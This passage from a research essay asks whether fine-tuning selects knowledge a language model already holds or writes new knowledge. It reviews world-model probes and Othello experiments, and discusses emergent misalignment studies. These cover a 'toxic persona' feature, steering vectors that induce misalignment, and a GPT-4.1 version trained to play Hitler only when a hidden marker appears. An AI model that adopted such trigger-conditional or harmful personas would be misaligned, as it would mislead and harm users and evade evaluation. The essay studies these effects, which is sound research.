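|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions apparently fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues along it, as Kepler might have done. This was also the more accurate method. A network given only two positions computes the force, as Newton would.

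The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, \frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\mathbf r_t$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions must compute the last term to predict well, and it can do so because $GM$ was 1 in all of Liu and colleagues' data. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied tenfold and can't be inferred from two positions, so a network with such a short history would probably have failed.

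The Keplerian networks present a more serious problem for the inductive bias probe. An ellipse and the speed of travel along it contain the same information as Newton's positions, velocities and central mass, but a function that is simple in one description can be complicated in the other. Vafa and colleagues used outputs that were linear in Newton's variables, so a network that had learned ellipses could extrapolate badly even though it had learned more than a collection of heuristics. They acknowledge that their method can only test a world model that someone has proposed. Running the probe again with outputs that are linear in the axes of the ellipse would test for Kepler's model. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so it is unknown whether their networks would extrapolate better after fine-tuning.

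### From small transformers to language models

This evidence comes mainly from small networks trained on only one kind of data. Language models are trained on physics textbooks as well as tables of positions, and on many more tasks than Park's seven. Park's results give some reason to expect that broader training produces better representations, but the seven-task model still failed to place Atlantis. The best support for the fragments view in language models is still indirect, because the in-context test used five solar systems and no fine-tuning.

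Researchers could adapt the inductive bias probe to test for a worldview. Many Victorian doctors blamed both malaria and cholera on bad air but regarded smallpox as contagious. A researcher could group diseases by their supposed Victorian causes, give each group an arbitrary label, and train a model already fine-tuned on old bird names on a few of the labeled diseases. If the model had adopted Victorian medicine, it should give malaria and cholera the same label more often than the original model would after the same training. Because the labels don't mention causes, the model couldn't succeed by repeating period phrases.

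These experiments are also limited because each has a single true world, whereas a language model learns from authors who disagree. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on mixtures of two games played on the same board. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two of the pieces it traps, and in another it removes the trapped pieces. The same sequence of moves can produce different boards, and the sequence has no label for the game.

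The networks predicted legal moves for both games almost as well as networks trained on only one, without building a separate board for each. Directions that Chawla and colleagues found using ordinary Othello could also change the network's representation of the board in the other game, nearly as effectively as directions found using that game. The representations differed mainly at squares where the rules were likely to conflict. A small group of computations in the middle layers tracked which game was in progress, and the researchers could adjust it to choose which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening. When the two games differed greatly, the network settled on one early instead of maintaining both possibilities.

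This is close to what the mixture view requires, with the game in the role of the speaker $z$. But the networks were trained from scratch on equal amounts of both games, and the researchers changed the game by editing activations. Fine-tuning such a network on a few openings that only one variant allows would show whether gradient descent changes the same part of the network or the network learns those openings as exceptions.

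## Does fine-tuning select stored knowledge or write new knowledge?

A network trained on two variants of Othello can hold the rules of both and switch between them. Fine-tuning a language model on old bird names might similarly make it use nineteenth-century material it had already learned. This would mean that fine-tuning selects stored knowledge, whereas the rival explanation is that it writes new knowledge into the weights.

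Fine-tuning must select some stored knowledge, since a list of bird names could not have taught the model about the telegraph. It is harder to establish how much new knowledge fine-tuning also writes, and whether it selects a whole worldview or many separate pieces.

### What would distinguish the two accounts

One clue is the number of examples. Picking one of a million stored speakers takes about 20 bits of information, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Specifying 1,000 independent yes-or-no claims takes 1,000 bits. Selection can therefore work with much less data. Three other kinds of evidence also bear on the question:

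| Evidence | If fine-tuning selects | If fine-tuning writes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | A few can change answers on many subjects | The number grows with the amount of new content |
| Same examples in a prompt | They cause a similar broad change | They change only what the prompt covers |
| Internal features | Features from before training become more active | New features or connections appear |
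| Old behaviour | It returns after a little further training | It returns slowly if new knowledge replaced the old |

The last test is the weakest. If fine-tuning added new knowledge alongside the old, the old behaviour could return quickly too.

### A persona from facts in the prompt

In 2026, researchers tested whether a chat model would take on a whole character without any change to its weights. They added up to 32 harmless questions and answers about Hitler's life to the conversation. Each covered a detail, such as where he was born, that doesn't identify him by itself. They then asked the model who it was and what it thought about unrelated subjects.

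The share of answers in which Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve. It rose steeply at around six facts and was close to 100% by fifteen. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90%. Both models also gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions, although the facts contained no ethics or politics. On 38 such questions, Llama's average alignment score, which a judge model rated from 0 to 100, fell from about 91 to 74. Facts about American presidents had a weaker effect, and only 40 to 60% of answers fit a president after 32 facts.

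This is good evidence of selection, because the prompt supplied neither the name nor the opinions. However, the model may have treated the list as an invitation to play someone. When a reader put fifteen of the questions and answers into a single message, Llama replied that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile. The researchers agree that characters induced by a prompt are largely role-play, but say early experiments suggest this is less true of those induced by fine-tuning.

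The method also failed on the data most relevant here. Putting up to 90 old bird names, German city names or Israeli dishes in the prompt left the persona essentially unchanged. The researchers suggest that such lists don't correspond to any coherent character in the pretraining text. But fine-tuning on the same kinds of data does change the model, so this can't be the whole explanation. If prompting and fine-tuning updated the same belief on the same evidence, they should succeed or fail on the same data.

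The difference may come from the amount of data, since the bird-name model saw 208 examples three times each. Putting all 208 in the prompt would be a simple check. If that also failed to reproduce the bird-name result, the result would depend on something that happens only when the weights change.

### Belief dynamics

The S-shaped curve matches a theory developed in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) for two ways of controlling a model without training it. One is to put examples in the prompt. The other is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs. To find a vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues subtracted the average activations for answers that didn't fit the persona from the average for answers that did.

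Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers as the persona, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the strength of the steering. The theory is that both methods add to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds before any intervention, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. For a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent, $\alpha$ would be zero and every example would add the same amount. Earlier studies found that in language models the benefit of the $n$th example shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, so the total benefit of $N$ examples is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$.

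The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + a\,m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For an illustration with invented values, let $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The probability of the persona is then:

| Examples | No steering | Steering towards it ($m = 1$) | Steering away ($m = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
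| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

Without steering, the model's behaviour hardly changes over the first four examples, then reaches the midpoint at the ninth. Steering moves the midpoint to either four or sixteen examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on the chat model Llama 3.1 8B, using five personas such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist. For each persona, they asked the model 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a particular statement. They fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour, then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities and at 0.97 with the actual crossover points. Qwen and Gemma models of similar size gave nearly the same results, though the correlation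 for Qwen's crossover points was 0.91.

Many S-shaped curves would correlate highly with data that rise from near 0 to near 1. The finding that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds is more specific evidence for a single adjustable quantity. But the test questions were of the same kind as the examples, so the experiment doesn't show that this quantity also controls answers about unrelated subjects. The equation also fails under strong steering, when the model's answers drift towards chance.

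### Does fine-tuning change the starting odds?

Researchers working with the Hitler facts proposed that fine-tuning changes $b$. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts, then tried to undo the effect by putting contrary examples in the prompt, such as an AI explaining that it has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the training data, the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified itself as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered 14%.

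A probability of 71% is odds of about 2.4 to 1, and 99% is odds of 99 to 1. After five passes, the contrary examples had to overcome odds about forty times higher, so it makes sense that they had less effect. But most theories would predict that longer training is harder to undo.

Two other results don't fit a single change in $b$. In the models trained for one or two passes, the first four to eight contrary examples made the persona more common. The researchers think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data. They also trained a version to play Hitler only when a question carried a special marker. Contrary examples reduced the persona from 60% to zero when they carried the marker, but raised it to 72% when they didn't. Describing this model with the equation would require separate starting odds for questions with and without the marker.

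### Old abilities beneath new behaviour

Earlier studies looked inside networks to see what fine-tuning had changed. For *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mainly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a network could give the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

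Networks with little earlier practice at counting b's apparently learned to do so by adding a small computation, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". They soon performed badly at their original task, as if they had forgotten it. But removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old ability and weakened the new one, and linear probes could still read the number of a's from the activations. At a learning rate ten times higher, the probes recovered less of the old count from these networks, so the size of the training steps affects how much of an old ability survives.

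The researchers repeated part of the test with models that write children's stories. One model had learned to write plot twists, and fine-tuning then reduced the share of its stories with a twist to 12%. A control model that had never been trained on twists had the same rate. After both models were trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the first model's rate was 56% and the control's was 31%. The first model had evidently kept some of its old ability, even though its behaviour had matched the control's before this training.

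In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger base model, Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read which object was in each of seven boxes, then had to name the contents of one. To find the circuit responsible, they replaced signals between parts of the network with signals from a scrambled version of the problem, and looked for the replacements that most reduced the probability of the correct answer. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

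They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of all other heads with its average:

| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly strengthens an existing mechanism, and the original circuit does retain at least 88% of each model's accuracy. But arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the original heads account for only six or seven of those points. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning had also brought other heads into the task. This falls somewhere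 between selecting and writing, because the added heads already existed but had not contributed noticeably to this task before.

### Persona features in misaligned models

Studies of emergent misalignment come closer to comparing worldviews. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the chat model GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features that did not depend on the later fine-tuning.

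The researchers ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most after fine-tuning. They then added each feature to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

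The original behaviour also returned quickly. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced them to 0.5%.

In 2026, Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open chat models from three families and found support for much of this. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from among those that had changed most almost never had such an effect. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the most effective feature made only 16% of answers misaligned, compared with 25% after fine-tuning, so a single feature was not enough to reproduce the full change.

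Fine-tuning on different subjects also seems to affect the same internal direction, according to several 2025 studies. Nadaf measured this in three copies of one chat model, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports. An index of how far their activations had shifted in a common direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same size. Nadaf also took the persona directions found before fine-tuning and added them to the original model. This made up to 45% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

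Removing those directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf's experiment doesn't show whether the rest came from other directions or whether the removal was less effective after training. All the measurements also started from a chat model, so the directions could have formed during assistant training instead of pretraining.

More generally, these methods are limited because they look for features or directions defined before the fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find existing features that have become stronger or weaker, but not new ones. Existing information can also move, as the truth direction did after Open Character Training. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning uses existing structure, but weak evidence that it adds nothing.

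### Evidence of new knowledge

Invented facts provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can write new knowledge. Teaching a model one invented fact typically took thousands of synthetic documents, far more than the number of bird names needed to make a model answer as if it were in another century. We would expect this difference if fine-tuning has to write the fact into the weights but only has to select stored knowledge of the century, though the different training formats may explain part of it.

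The current year is a less obvious case. Although every model was pretrained on text about 1988, fine-tuning on shifted dates changed the year the model stated without properly changing its verb tenses. If pretraining had stored 1988 as a complete alternative present, selecting it should have changed both.

Damage to unrelated knowledge is harder to interpret. Training on opinion surveys lowered a small model's exam scores, and training on false facts made plain truths and falsehoods harder to tell apart. If fine-tuning only selected a speaker, these losses would have to come from that speaker's ignorance. New knowledge could also have overwritten the old, or the old knowledge might still be there behind a wrapper, as in the letter-counting networks. One could test this by retraining the survey model on a few exam questions. If its scores recovered quickly on subjects absent from the retraining,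 the old knowledge had probably survived.

### How selection and writing can occur together

One training run can both select and write, because either can make the training answers more likely.

Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.001 to an old bird name, and its nineteenth-century speaker would assign 0.2. The training loss for the answer is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so selecting that speaker lowers the loss from 6.9 to 1.6. Fine-tuning can lower it further only by teaching the model which old name belongs to this bird, either by strengthening a weakly stored association or by adding a new one.

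Testing the model on birds left out of the training set could distinguish selection from memorisation. If fine-tuning selects stored knowledge, the model should use old names for those birds too, whereas memorised names should help only with birds in the training set.

There is some evidence of this combination in misaligned models. After Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on health advice, its broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the model they had retrained on secure code. The narrow habit persisted without most of the broad persona. Another example is the version of GPT-4.1 that played Hitler only after a marker. The marker had no connection with Hitler before training, so fine-tuning must have written that condition, even if the character came from pretraining.

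Vetter and colleagues suggest a similar interpretation of their results, in which fine-tuning attaches a persona learned in pretraining to the role of the assistant. The only new knowledge would then be the connection between the persona and the role.

### Why easy elicitation doesn't imply a single stored world

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause a large change in a model's behavior even if the model never stored that behavior as one unit. The old bird names might activate a general representation of the nineteenth century, which makes the model more likely to draw on many things it stored separately, such as steamships, formal prose and a smaller United States.

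The belief-dynamics equation suggests a way to test whether the model stores a single worldview or a separate association with the period for each subject. If it stores a single worldview, answers on every subject should change after about the same amount of training. Separate associations should each have their own value of $\gamma$. With the invented numbers above, answers on a subject with $\gamma = 2$ change after 9 examples, and answers on one with $\gamma = 1$ change after 36. A model trained on 20 examples would usually give nineteenth-century answers on the first subject and modern answers on the second.

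The prompts about Hitler gave mixed results on this point. In both models, identity and alignment changed at about the same number of facts, as we would expect if one belief controls both. But questions about AI and society hardly changed, perhaps because the character has no obvious opinion on them.

The persona features fit the idea of separate pieces better. Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad advice activated different combinations of features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern. The three strongest features Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B each produced a different character: a would-be world ruler, a moraliser about gender and a political agitator. A fine-tuned model that shows traits of all three may be combining characters that appeared separately in its pretraining text.
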